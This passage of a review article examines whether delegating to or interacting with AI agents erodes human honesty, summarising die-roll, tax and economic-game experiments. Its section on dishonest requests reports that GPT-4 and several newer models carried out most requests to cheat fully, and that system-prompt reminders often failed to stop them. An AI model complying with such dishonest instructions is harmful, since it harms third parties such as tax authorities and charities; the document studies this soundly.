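# Do people lower their moral standards after prolonged interaction with amoral AI agents?

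## What it means for moral standards to fall, and how it is measured

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person and has some freedom in how it does them. Such systems now answer customers, set prices, invest money, write computer code and help decide whom to hire. People give them orders, ask them for advice, work beside them and, in some jobs, review their work. Whether this contact changes people's morals is a question in behavioural ethics, the branch of psychology and economics that studies what people do when they could gain by breaking a rule. Researchers in that field have long known that people corrupt one another, for example when a colleague cheats and gets away with it or a boss makes it plain that he would rather not know. The worry is that AI agents could have the same effect, perhaps a stronger one, because they have no conscience to stop them. This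 is hard to test, partly because "lower moral standards" can mean several different things.

### Amoral agents and moral cost

An amoral agent is a system that carries out tasks without guilt, shame or fear of blame. An immoral agent, such as an accountant who embezzles, does wrong despite having a conscience or at least something to fear from exposure. A rental-pricing algorithm mentioned in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) is an amoral case. It engaged in unlawful price fixing, and its marketing promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". Only the people who sold and used the algorithm could have had qualms about this.

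The accountant bears a moral cost that the algorithm does not, which is the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as a wrongdoer. Köbis and colleagues base their account of delegation on this cost. The person who hands over a task, whom economists call the principal, feels some of this discomfort when ordering something dishonest, but less if the order can stay vague. A human who receives the order feels it too, and may refuse even when refusing loses money. A machine doesn't feel it, so this second check on dishonesty is missing unless somebody has built in a substitute.

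Developers train chatbots to decline requests for hate speech or for help with a crime, and a polite refusal can look a lot like a moral scruple. The system is still amoral by the definition above, because it loses nothing whether it declines or complies. It refuses only what its training and instructions lead it to refuse. When Köbis and colleagues asked language models to misreport die rolls, an explicit ban on that exact act, added at the end of the user's request, curbed the cheating best. Refusals may still matter for the user. Using an assistant that often refuses is a different experience from using one that never does, and there is no reason to assume that both affect people in the same way.

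### Judging, doing and sanctioning

A moral standard is the line a person draws between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Researchers can measure it by what people judge to be wrong, what they do themselves, or what they are willing to punish in others. These often don't change together, although people commonly speak as if they do.

A person's conduct, moral judgement and readiness to sanction others can each decline separately. For example, a restaurant owner thinks fake online reviews are wrong, has never posted one, and reports rivals who do. She then tells a marketing agent to raise her rating, without asking how, and it posts forty invented reviews. Her conduct has got worse, but she would still sincerely say that fake reviews are wrong, and she still reports her rivals. If she instead came to see fake reviews as harmless exaggeration, only her judgement would have changed. She would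 still post none, because the platform bans people it catches, and would still report rivals, because they take her customers. In a third case, she still thinks fake reviews are wrong and posts none, but her readiness to sanction has declined, and she stops reporting rivals because she has grown used to machine-written praise online.

The owner with the marketing agent is a new example of moral disengagement, which psychologists have studied for decades. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argued that people keep to their standards mainly through self-sanctions, especially the self-condemnation they expect to feel if they break them. These sanctions work only when something activates them. Moral disengagement refers to the ways people switch off self-blame for an act they would normally condemn, which allows people with the same standards to behave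 quite differently in different circumstances. Bandura's starkest example is military training, which turns civilians into fighters by recasting killing as the defence of something worthy, without altering their moral standards.

Bandura identified four points at which moral disengagement can occur. People can make the act seem acceptable by giving it a noble purpose, using a euphemism or comparing it to something worse. They can minimize their own role by attributing responsibility to an authority or spreading it across a group. They can ignore or play down the harm. They can also blame the victims or deny them full humanity.

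AI agents seem most useful for minimising one's own role in a harm and for keeping the harm out of sight. Bandura described officials who arrange not to know about harm by leaving obvious questions unasked and giving approval indirectly. Anyone can do the same by giving an AI agent a goal without saying how to reach it. Bandura also saw that leaders of such schemes face a difficulty, because subordinates who disowned all responsibility would work only when watched. A good functionary therefore has to feel a strong duty to superiors but no accountability for the damage. That is an odd combination to produce in a person, whereas software has no feeling of accountability to remove.

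Disengagement has also been linked to weaker intentions to seek justice when members of one's own group commit political violence, according to research cited in *'It's not just immoral!'*, a paper on how observers see wrongdoers. But how people judge wrongdoers doesn't always match how severely they punish them. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), evaluators assessed people who had acted selfishly after taking advice from an AI or a human. They held the selfish decision-makers more responsible when the advice had come from an AI, but did not punish them more severely. Whether a study finds that the source of advice matters can therefore depend on whether it measures responsibility or punishment.

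Wrongdoing can also spread through a population in which nobody's standards change. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them in dealings with other people. Each person's preferences stay fixed within an interaction, but the agents alter which kinds of preference do well, and so how common each kind becomes over time. The paper expressly distinguishes this from a "within-person erosion of moral preferences". Köbis and colleagues point out that cheating can also increase if delegating becomes easy and frequent, even though each person who delegates is exactly as honest as before. National fraud statistics would look much the same whether standards had fallen or one of these other changes had occurred, which is one reason researchers on this question rely so heavily on experiments.

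### Four roles for a corrupting machine

In 2021, before ChatGPT popularized chatbots, Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan described four roles in which an AI agent, like a person, might corrupt someone.

As a role model, the machine does something unethical and people copy it. The three researchers found little sign of this in adults, who mostly do not conform to machines as they do to people, though the studies concerned non-moral matters such as perceptual judgements. Children seemed more open to influence. As an adviser, the machine recommends unethical behaviour. The evidence for this role came from one large experiment, in which AI advice and human advice to break a rule for profit corrupted people equally. As a partner, the machine cheats together with the person, who can then share the blame with it. The researchers acknowledged that much of what they said about partners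 was speculation.

They worried most about delegates, which carry out the unethical act on someone's behalf. An AI delegate combines anonymity, distance from the victim and a low risk of detection, which are most of the conditions known to encourage dishonesty. They grouped delegates with partners as "enablers", which let people act on selfish wishes they already had while still feeling decent. They called role models and advisers "influencers", which affect what a person believes to be right. In the terms used above, enablers threaten conduct and influencers threaten judgement. They thought AI influencers were no more corrupting than human ones on any single occasion, but warned that a small effect adds up when it is repeated across millions of users.

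The 2021 paper behind that ranking reported no documented case of a machine giving unethical advice of its own accord, so its mild view of advisers needs checking against the chatbots people now consult daily. The ranking also leaves out how people treat machines. People lie to them, cheat them and sometimes kick them, and according to one old argument, this coarsens the person who does it.

### Four claims of rising strength

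Headlines about AI and morals tend to slide between claims that need very different evidence:

1. People behave worse through a machine, or towards one, than they do on their own account or towards a person.
2. Having dealt with the machine, they then behave worse towards other people.
3. The change is still there after the session has ended, days or weeks later.
4. The change grows with months of exposure.

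Plenty of evidence supports the claim about behaviour towards machines. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that people behaved less prosocially and were less morally engaged with artificial partners than with human ones. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to play more selfishly when computer players were present.

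This behavior does not show moral decline. A player who takes money from a computer may simply have noticed that the computer has no use for it, and no standard has fallen if there is no victim. What matters is whether the player then treats people, who can be hurt, any differently. Researchers call such a change carry-over, or spillover, and they have to measure it separately because it cannot be inferred from how people treat bots.

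The effect can also be good. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found a case in which delegation made people more prosocial. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), concludes that whether AI strengthens or weakens cooperation depends on who the partner is, how it behaves and what rules govern the group. A fair test must therefore be able to detect either a rise or a fall in moral standards.

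### What the strongest claim would require

If a survey found that people who had worked with AI agents for a year padded their expenses more than people who had not, it would be weak evidence that the agents lowered their standards, because dishonest people may seek machines out. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn and others that found this preference. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is hard to attribute to who chose to work with the machine.

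A study needs a human comparison partner to show whether an effect depends on the partner being a machine. People pick up bad habits from selfish humans too, so a group that meets a selfish bot must be compared with a group that meets an equally selfish person. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, made this comparison in two experiments with 4,171 participants. They told some people that their partner was a bot and others that it was another participant. A script made the partner's moves in both cases, so only the label differed.

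Their design has no group that skipped the first partner. If people who met a "human" later cooperate more than people who met a bot, the bot may have made one group less cooperative, or the "human" may have made the other more cooperative. Only a comparison with a no-contact group can show which happened. In the second case, the harm would come from losing human company, and a better-behaved bot might not repair it.

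The person whom participants can harm at the end of a study must be a human they have not dealt with before, because treating the same partner badly could be simple retaliation. Participants must also believe that this person is real. In Harrell and Traeger's first study, people who had played a bot were more suspicious that their next partner, a real participant, was fake, and that suspicion alone might have made them less generous. Harrell and Traeger changed how they paired people for the second study, and the gap in suspicion disappeared.

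The timing of the measurement also matters. Harrell and Traeger's participants finished everything, including play with both partners, in about 10 minutes on average in one study and 13 in the other. The reduction they call "lasting" lasted into another ten rounds of play. A delayed measurement would test people again after a week or a month. To show that the effect grows, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of contact and measure them repeatedly over months. Such studies are expensive, and participants drop out.

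### The games

Most of the evidence comes from small games with real money. In the die-roll task, a participant sees a die roll and is paid according to the number they report. At one cent per pip, ten honest reports earn 35 cents on average, while ten reports of a six earn 60. When participants roll the die in private, the researcher cannot prove that any one of them lied. Honest totals fall within five cents of 35 only about two-thirds of the time, so a person who claims 42 cents may just be lucky, but luck does not explain an average of 42 across several hundred people.

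Köbis and colleagues instead showed the die on a screen and gave everyone the same ten rolls, which add up to 35. This let them classify each person as honest, partly cheating or fully cheating. However, people tend to be more honest when they know the computer has a record of the roll. Cheating on the task predicts some real misconduct, including fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive sales practices, even though the stakes are tiny and only the experimenter loses.

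In the prisoner's dilemma, one player's choice can harm another. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, each might earn $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns $4 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player always earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Harrell and Traeger used a repeated version with four scripts for the first partner: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, or "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the participant's last move.

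Repeated games make it harder to infer people's moral standards from how much they cooperate. Cooperating with a partner who plays tit for tat benefits even a purely selfish player, as long as more rounds are coming. A drop in cooperation may therefore reflect less trust in the partner, or less patience, with no change in what the person thinks is decent.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum, say $10, and the other has to accept the result. The dictator has no strategic reason to give, so the amount given is a fairly clean measure of generosity, at least when a researcher is watching. Experimenters can also make the participant the recipient and vary who divides the money.

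*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung, Longoni and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,425 people. According to SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, an AI or a human first gave participants an unfair share of money or time, much less than another person got. Participants then decided whether to punish a different human who had treated someone else unfairly.

That second decision is third-party punishment, which in its standard form means giving up money to penalise someone who wronged another person. An observer might give up $1 to take $3 from a stingy dictator. This is the closest laboratory measure of a standard in the sanctioning sense. A person who declines to punish may think the unfairness is acceptable, or may just want to keep the dollar. Random assignment should make thrift equally common in both groups, so a difference in punishment between them needs some other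 explanation.

### Reading the results

When the outcome is yes or no, such as honest or dishonest, researchers usually report an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that a thing happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the first study by Köbis and colleagues, 95% of the people who reported their own die rolls were honest, so their odds of honesty were 95 to 5, or 19. Among people who had to spell out rules for a machine, about 75% were honest, for odds of about 3. The odds ratio is 19 divided by 3, or about 6.3; the published figure, from unrounded data, is 6.27. The honest share was about a quarter larger among people who reported their own rolls, not six times as large, and the share of cheats was five times as large among those who spelled out rules.

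An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that the event became less likely. In their first study, Harrell and Traeger report a ratio of 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.64) for cooperating with a new human partner after playing a bot rather than a supposed human, so the odds were roughly halved. The change in the percentage of people who cooperate depends on how many would have done so otherwise. A ratio of 0.48 would lower a cooperation rate of 50% to about 32%, and a rate of 90% to about 81%.

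For outcomes on a scale, such as cents reported or dollars given, the usual measure is Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individuals around their average). If one group reports 38 cents and another 35, and the standard deviation is 6, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When d is 0.5, about 69% of the higher group lie above the lower group's average, compared with 58% when d is 0.2 and 50% when there is no difference. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 roughly converts it to d, so Harrell and Traeger's odds ratio of 0.48 corresponds to a d of about 0.4, ignoring the sign.

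These labels describe how much two groups overlap, and a small effect can still be harmful. Köbis and colleagues note that a drop of two percentage points in tax compliance would be impossible to notice in any one taxpayer but can add up to a large loss for the treasury.

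## Cheating through a machine

Long before they had software to help, people found ways to profit from a wrong without openly committing it. Researchers base their expectations of AI delegation largely on experiments in which one person passed a selfish choice to another or chose not to see its consequences.

### Moral wiggle room

Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), asked whether generosity in the dictator game shows real concern for the other player. In one version, described in *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the dictator could either take $6 and leave $1 for someone else, or take $5 and leave $5. Most people chose the even split. The researchers then gave the decision to two people, and the unfair split went ahead only if both chose it. Each was now much more likely to choose it, since the other could have prevented the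 harm.

In another version, participants could click a button to learn how their choice would affect the other player. Many preferred not to know, and fair behaviour declined. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original paper, Larson and Capra (2009) repeated this experiment double-blind, with controls for other explanations, and got the same result.

These people gained plausible deniability, the ability to deny a bad intention and be believed. They might need to convince a boss, a judge or themselves. Zoe Rahwan, one of the two lead researchers on the delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, gives a tax example in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?* A taxpayer can tell someone exactly how to lie on the form, or can say "minimize my tax burden" and avoid looking at how it is done. The return may be equally false either way,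 but only the first taxpayer has to explicitly ask for a lie.

Human delegates offer this kind of cover, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues review several experiments on it. In one, by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, dictators who acted through an agent tended to pick the agents who would give least, and donations fell. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) added the threat of punishment, and more people chose to delegate because doing so shifted the punishment to the agent. But the agents, who now risked being punished, tended to choose fairer splits, and outcomes were about as fair as without delegation.

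In the second result, delegation did little damage because the delegate could suffer for a selfish decision and so had a motive to resist one. This is a reason to worry about machines, because that threat can't deter a program.

### Rules, examples and a dial

Köbis and colleagues tested how much it matters what a principal has to state explicitly. A delegation interface is the means by which a principal instructs a machine, and some interfaces let the principal leave far more unsaid than others. In Study 1, they randomly assigned 597 Americans to report ten die rolls themselves or through one of three interfaces.

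One group wrote rules stating which number the machine should report for each face of the die, so full cheating meant entering a six for every face. Another group trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports. One set was honest, one sometimes inflated the roll, and one reported only sixes. Each set showed ten rolls but only five of the reports, because programmers also rarely look through all their data. The remaining group set a dial with seven notches from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

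| How people reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each of the ten rolls | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Choose a report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Example data | Pick one of three training sets | about 50% |
| Goal dial | Pick one of seven settings | about 15% |

Study 2, with 801 people, produced nearly the same percentages, although those in the delegation groups could now choose to report for themselves. About half delegated whichever interface they had, though the researchers had expected the vaguer interfaces to attract more people. Those who chose to delegate cheated at rates very similar to those of people who had no choice, as Rahwan points out in the interview. That counts against the explanation that machines mainly attract people who were going to cheat anyway, because people who chose to delegate should then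 have cheated clearly more than people who had to.

None of this involved AI in the current sense. For the dial, Köbis and colleagues wrote a short program that took the true rolls and changed numbers at random until they added up to a target set by the notch. The training data went into a simple routine that shifted reports upwards by amounts seen in earlier players. Any effect the dial has on people therefore does not require an intelligent machine, and better models will not make the result out of date.

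### Is turning a dial the same as lying?

Only 5% of people cheated on their own, compared with about 85% of those using a dial. These figures come from quite different acts, and the researchers had to decide what would count as honest in each, so the gap may not mean that AI makes people cheat.

Only one of the dial's seven settings, "maximize accuracy", counted as honest. A participant who set the dial at random would choose it 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. One who picked a training set at random would be honest a third of the time. Part of the drop in honesty down the table could therefore be due to participants having more dishonest options to choose from.

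Random turning of the dial can't be the whole explanation, because many people did want the extra money. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent, whereas random turning would put only a sixth of them at the profit end. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the size of the reports instead of sorting people into categories.

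It is harder to say whether they were lying. A person who sees a two and reports a six has made a false statement, but one who sets a dial to the middle has stated nothing and only chosen how much weight a device gives to profit. It seems fair to hold her to much the same standard if she knows the device will then misreport the rolls, but less fair if she doesn't know, or believes the experimenter is inviting her to pick any setting she likes.

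*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities in an experiment with 788 people, all of whom used the seven-notch dial. Half of them also saw a preview table that showed how the program would report ten sample rolls at any setting, and what the total would be. The notch next to full accuracy raised the total from 35 cents to 39, and the last one raised it to 60. Independently of this, half of the participants saw the original labels, while the others saw a dial that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating".

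The preview table made no difference to cheating. On a scale where 1 is full honesty, the average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it, a gap well within chance. People did use the table. They tried between seven and eight settings on average before choosing one, compared with about three without it, and they afterwards predicted their payoffs more accurately, so they understood better what the machine would do.

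People chose more honest settings when the dial was labelled with "honesty" and "cheating" instead of the neutral wording. The share choosing full honesty rose from 11% to 30%, the share choosing the maximum fell from 31% to 20%, and the average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56.

Participants who could see exactly what would happen cheated just as much. This doesn't fit well with the simplest account of plausible deniability, in which people cheat through machines because they can tell themselves they didn't know what would happen. Participants seem to have valued not having to call it cheating. But the neutral labels may also have persuaded some people that they weren't cheating. Engelmann and colleagues themselves ask what is wrong with maximizing profit in a paid online experiment. Under the neutral labels, participants rated high settings as more permissible and felt more honest about their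 own choice. They reported little guilt under either wording.

If the neutral dial misled people about the rules, their standards had not dropped, because they were applying their usual standards to what looked like a legitimate option. But such a misunderstanding can't explain all the dishonesty, because 70% of those who saw the word "cheating" still chose something short of full honesty, compared with the 5% who cheated in person in Study 1. The comparison is loose, since the two experiments drew on different samples and Engelmann and colleagues had no group that reported its own rolls. People may also take a dial that openly offers cheating as a sign that cheating is allowed. Even so, people seem to find it easier to set a level of dishonesty than to tell the lies one at a time.

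### The same request to a person and to a machine

In Studies 1 and 2, no participants used a dial to instruct a human assistant. The groups differed both in what participants had to spell out and in whether a machine was involved, and Engelmann and colleagues argue that the interfaces are too dissimilar to support firm psychological conclusions. It is hard to tell from these studies how much of the cheating was due to the machine.

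The best clue in these experiments is that people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than people who reported in person. Köbis and colleagues had expected the two groups to be about equally honest, because such rules leave almost no room for denial. Perhaps a machine makes lying easier even when the instruction is plain. But the difference may also arise because rule-writers decide once, in advance, about hypothetical rolls, while people who report in person see the true number on the screen ten times. A group that wrote rules for a human clerk would have helped to separate these explanations.

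Study 3 came closer to such a comparison. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot, and to report ten rolls themselves. Afterwards the participants stated which numbers they had wanted each agent to report. By that measure about 25% of the instructions were dishonest, roughly the same as with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the machine than from the person. Outside raters judged more of the instructions to be dishonest (40%), but they also saw no difference between those written for the human and those written for the chatbot.

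Each participant wrote both instructions in one sitting, and a wish to be consistent may have hidden a small difference. Study 4, which was larger, did find a difference. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, which carried a 35% "tax" that went to the Red Cross. They could write instructions for a person or a chatbot to declare it for them. The researchers analysed data from 695 people after excluding 41 probable bots and 257 participants whose instructions made no sense, often because they had misunderstood the task.

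On average, principals meant the human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and the machine to declare 82.9%. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny, and would cost the Red Cross about 0.7 cents per dollar earned. It appeared only in what principals later said they had intended, and neither human raters nor language models could detect it in the wording of the instructions.

Another experiment points the other way. Principals chose an agent after seeing how each had reported die rolls in the past, instead of writing instructions. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, much as Hamman's dictators had, but they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. They may have found it more embarrassing to hire a person they knew was dishonest than to select a program whose false reports could pass for errors.

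Most of the rise in cheating thus seems to come from the interface. Moving from explicit rules to a dial cut honesty by about 60 percentage points, while replacing a human agent with a machine changed intentions by about two points at most when the manner of asking stayed the same. Machines could still contribute to cheating, because software companies can offer such a dial to millions of customers, whereas people can hardly set another person to "maximize profit" on a seven-point scale.

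### A hundred dishonest requests

Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and 869 in the tax task. They gave the principals' instructions to these people and to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The human agents did not know whether an instruction was meant for a person or a machine. They had a reason to obey, because they could earn up to 50 cents in one task and a dollar in the other by reporting what the principal wanted.

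Nearly all human agents followed honest instructions, and so did GPT-4. When asked to cheat fully in the die-roll task, human agents fully complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. People's failure to understand hints does not explain the gap, because the requests could be as plain as "please cheat for the maximum", and the gap remained when outside raters, instead of the principals, decided which instructions asked for full cheating.

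Suppose a firm receives 100 requests to cheat fully on die rolls. Human agents would carry out 42 of them, and GPT-4 would carry out 93. Each full cheat brings in 25 unearned cents, so the loss rises from $10.50 to $23.25, not counting agents who cheated only a little. The principals are no less honest than before and have made the same requests, but wrongdoing has increased because the firm replaced employees, some of whom had scruples, with a system that had none.

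In the tax results, human agents cheated as often as GPT-4 but hid less income. Köbis and colleagues report that when principals asked for full evasion, both kinds of agent declared the whole income in 35% of cases. Human agents declared part of the income in 39% of cases and none in 26%, whereas GPT-4 declared part in only 4% and otherwise declared none. A hundred requests would therefore produce about 65 false returns from either kind of agent, but GPT-4's would hide much more income, a difference that would matter a good deal to a tax authority.

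These volunteers may have been more willing to refuse than employees would be. Refusing cost them at most a dollar, and the person instructing them was a stranger who could not sack them. An accountant who gets the same request from her manager could lose her job by refusing, so the gap between people and machines could be narrower in an office. But if she complies, she also risks losing her licence and being prosecuted, which the volunteers did not.

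### Forbidding the machine to cheat

Developers can try to prevent such cheating with guardrails, which are measures to stop a model from producing something its developer or operator does not want. Köbis and colleagues tested three increasingly blunt messages on GPT-4 and three newer models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3). A general message reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. A more specific one stated that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is dishonest. The bluntest forbade the model to misreport rolls "under any circumstances". The researchers placed each message either in the system prompt, which the operator writes and the user does not see, or at the end of the user's instruction.

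Without any of these messages, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating on die rolls, and the other three models with 98%. GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six combinations of message and position. The three newer models still complied more often than not under five of the six, and all became mostly honest only when the explicit ban came at the end of the user's instruction.

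The models complied less often in the tax task to begin with, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than misreporting dice rolls. Messages added to the user's instruction worked fairly well in this task, except on Llama, but a system-prompt reminder that misreporting income is dishonest had no detectable effect.

The most effective guardrail, a sentence forbidding the specific form of cheating, is hard to rely on because a user who wants to cheat will not add it. An operator could attach it automatically, but would first have to anticipate every form of cheating users might request and write a ban for each. A general appeal to integrity in the system prompt would be far easier to maintain, but it was among the measures that failed on the newer models.

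Köbis and colleagues suggest that newer models resisted correction because developers had trained them harder to please users. That is a guess based on one older model and three newer ones. All four date from 2023 and 2024 and have since been replaced, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to how a current model would respond. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) nevertheless expects dishonest behaviour to increase as people use more artificial delegates, because developers design AI systems to please and the systems therefore tend to comply with dishonest requests. It calls for research on ways to prevent this, either when the agent is designed or while it is running. The forecast depends on developers leaving that tendency in place, and they could choose to change it.

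Better refusals would also do little to stop people cheating through the dial. A model can refuse a request to "please cheat", but an honest shopkeeper would also ask it to "maximize my profit". Rahwan makes the same point about audit logs: an auditor can see that a user asked for maximum profit, but not whether he meant it innocently. Her colleague Nils Köbis therefore wants limits on instructions that state only a goal, at least in sensitive areas such as finance, healthcare and law enforcement. The labelling experiment suggests a simpler measure, which is to label the dishonest option as dishonest. Companies that profit from that option have little reason to do so voluntarily.

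### Who gets the blame

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that Lufthansa, its main domestic competitor, had become much more expensive. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's cartel office, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether this is true in *Hiding Behind Machines*.

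Researchers brought 149 people into a laboratory at a German university, where each solved ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether to let one of their own answers or one of an agent's determine another participant's pay. Some had a human agent, and others had an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could reward or fine the decision-maker up to €4, and stated the amount in advance for each possible outcome.

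Rewards did not depend on who had solved the puzzle when the outcome was good. After a failure, people who had relied on a machine received an average reward of about €1.30, compared with €0.85 for people who had failed by themselves. People who had delegated to another person who then failed were not rewarded significantly more than those who had failed by themselves (€0.83 against €0.73). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another human.

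The evidence for this is weak. The gap in the machine group is barely significant (p = 0.041), and the lack of a significant gap in the other group doesn't show that the two gaps differ. No one cheated, either. The harm came from honest mistakes, and the average "punishment" was only a smaller reward. Participants also made little use of the opportunity. About 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who delegated were mainly people who thought they had done badly on the puzzles, and they seem to have been more concerned about the other person's pay than about their own reputation.

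Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, found signs of a more self-serving motive in a dictator game. Participants divided $10 with a recipient and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. If they did, ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% involved it, even though this made the experiment take much longer, which people normally avoid. Those participants gave significantly less. A control group could instead involve an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps, which let the researchers isolate the effect of seeing the AI as an agent that can bear some responsibility.

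Tontrup and Sprigman found that prosocial participants, who are more uncomfortable breaking a norm of fairness, were significantly more likely to use ChatGPT. So were participants who attributed more responsibility to it. People who chose to involve ChatGPT might still have been planning to give less anyway, but these results count against the simplest version of that objection, in which selfish people are the ones who choose the AI. An amoral agent may be most tempting to people with fairly high standards, because they have the most discomfort to avoid by letting it take the blame.

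The evidence on guilt is less clear. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about many moral emotions after each study and found no clear pattern. Feier and colleagues cite an earlier dictator-game experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp, in which people who shared a decision with a machine felt about as guilty and responsible as people who shared it with another human. Delegation may still work by making cheating feel less wrong, but researchers have not clearly detected this effect with questionnaires.

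### When delegation makes people behave better

Other researchers have found that acting through a machine can improve conduct. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) studied dilemmas with self-driving cars in which a choice that suits one driver harms the group. People cooperated more when they programmed their cars than when they made the driving decisions themselves. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch told Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, that the team had expected more selfishness because of earlier work on human intermediaries.

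They argue that this happens because programming a car in advance makes selfish short-term rewards less salient. A driver sees a gap in the traffic and takes it, while someone programming a car thinks about how cars ought to behave in general.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues found something similar in a game modelled on problems such as climate change. Six players start with 40 units of money each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything. A fair share is 20 units, half of each player's money, but anyone can pay less and hope the others make up the difference.

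When people played directly, 8 of 12 groups (67%) reached the target. When each player instead chose one of five ready-made programs to play the whole game, 13 of 15 groups (87%) did, and when players configured a program themselves, 7 of 8 did. The researchers labelled the ready-made programs only with letters, so the names could not draw players towards the generous ones. If two more of the groups that played directly had succeeded, the gap between them and the groups using ready-made programs would almost have disappeared. Payoffs were also more unequal when programs played, so some players were making up for others' low contributions.

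Even if the improvement is real, the machine may not be the cause. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe a further study by de Melo in which people acted more fairly through programmed agents than in person. The result was the same when participants stated beforehand what they would do in every possible situation, without any mention of programming an agent. The die-roll studies lacked this control. In these games, deciding in advance made people act more fairly, and having them program a machine is one way to make them do that.

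Deciding in advance may also help to reconcile these findings with the cheating. In a cooperation game, the temptation to be selfish builds up during play, as people see others holding back and fear being exploited. People who fix a program beforehand can't give in to that temptation. In the die-roll task, acting in the moment favours honesty, because participants see the true number and have to type a different one to lie. Setting a dial beforehand spares them that moment. On this view, delegation weakens whatever pressures people would feel when acting, so its effect on conduct depends on whether those pressures mostly encourage good or bad behaviour. This remains a conjecture, because none of the studies described here tested both kinds of task with the same interface.

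Delegating a decision to a machine does not always make it more or less selfish. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports experiments on social games in which participants could secretly let a language model decide for them. They did so about 41% of the time, and payoffs were about the same as when people knew they were dealing with a human. People treated partners who had chosen to delegate much like partners whose decisions the model had taken over at random. However, Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several negotiation and trading studies in which people designed agents that bargained more selfishly than people usually do in person.

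Both lines of research also found that most people would rather not delegate. In Studies 3 and 4 by Köbis and colleagues, principals reported for themselves and through both kinds of agent, and 74% then said they would prefer to do such a task themselves in future. The preference was strongest among the honest, but most of those who had cheated shared it. Most players in the climate game also wanted to make their own decisions next time, even though the programs had a better record. Köbis and colleagues suggest that designers should always let people do a task themselves, or make that the default.

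That might help with small tasks. Reporting ten die rolls takes a couple of minutes, so delegating it saves almost no work. But a landlord who lets software set the rents on two hundred flats saves a lot of work. He has a good reason to delegate, unrelated to his morals, and the profit dial comes with the software.

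## Lying to a machine and taking advantage of it

A person may gain by deceiving the software that an insurer uses to take claims, a shop uses to process refunds or a tax office uses to screen returns. Several experiments have found that people lie more to such machines than to human clerks, though not under all conditions. Whether this means their standards have fallen depends largely on whom they are cheating.

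### Ten coin tosses over Skype

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs (about $2), and nobody else could see the coin. The 468 people in the first experiment reported in one of four ways. Some spoke to an experimenter on Skype with the video off, and some typed to the experimenter in a Skype chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated line that asked for each result in an experimenter's recorded voice.

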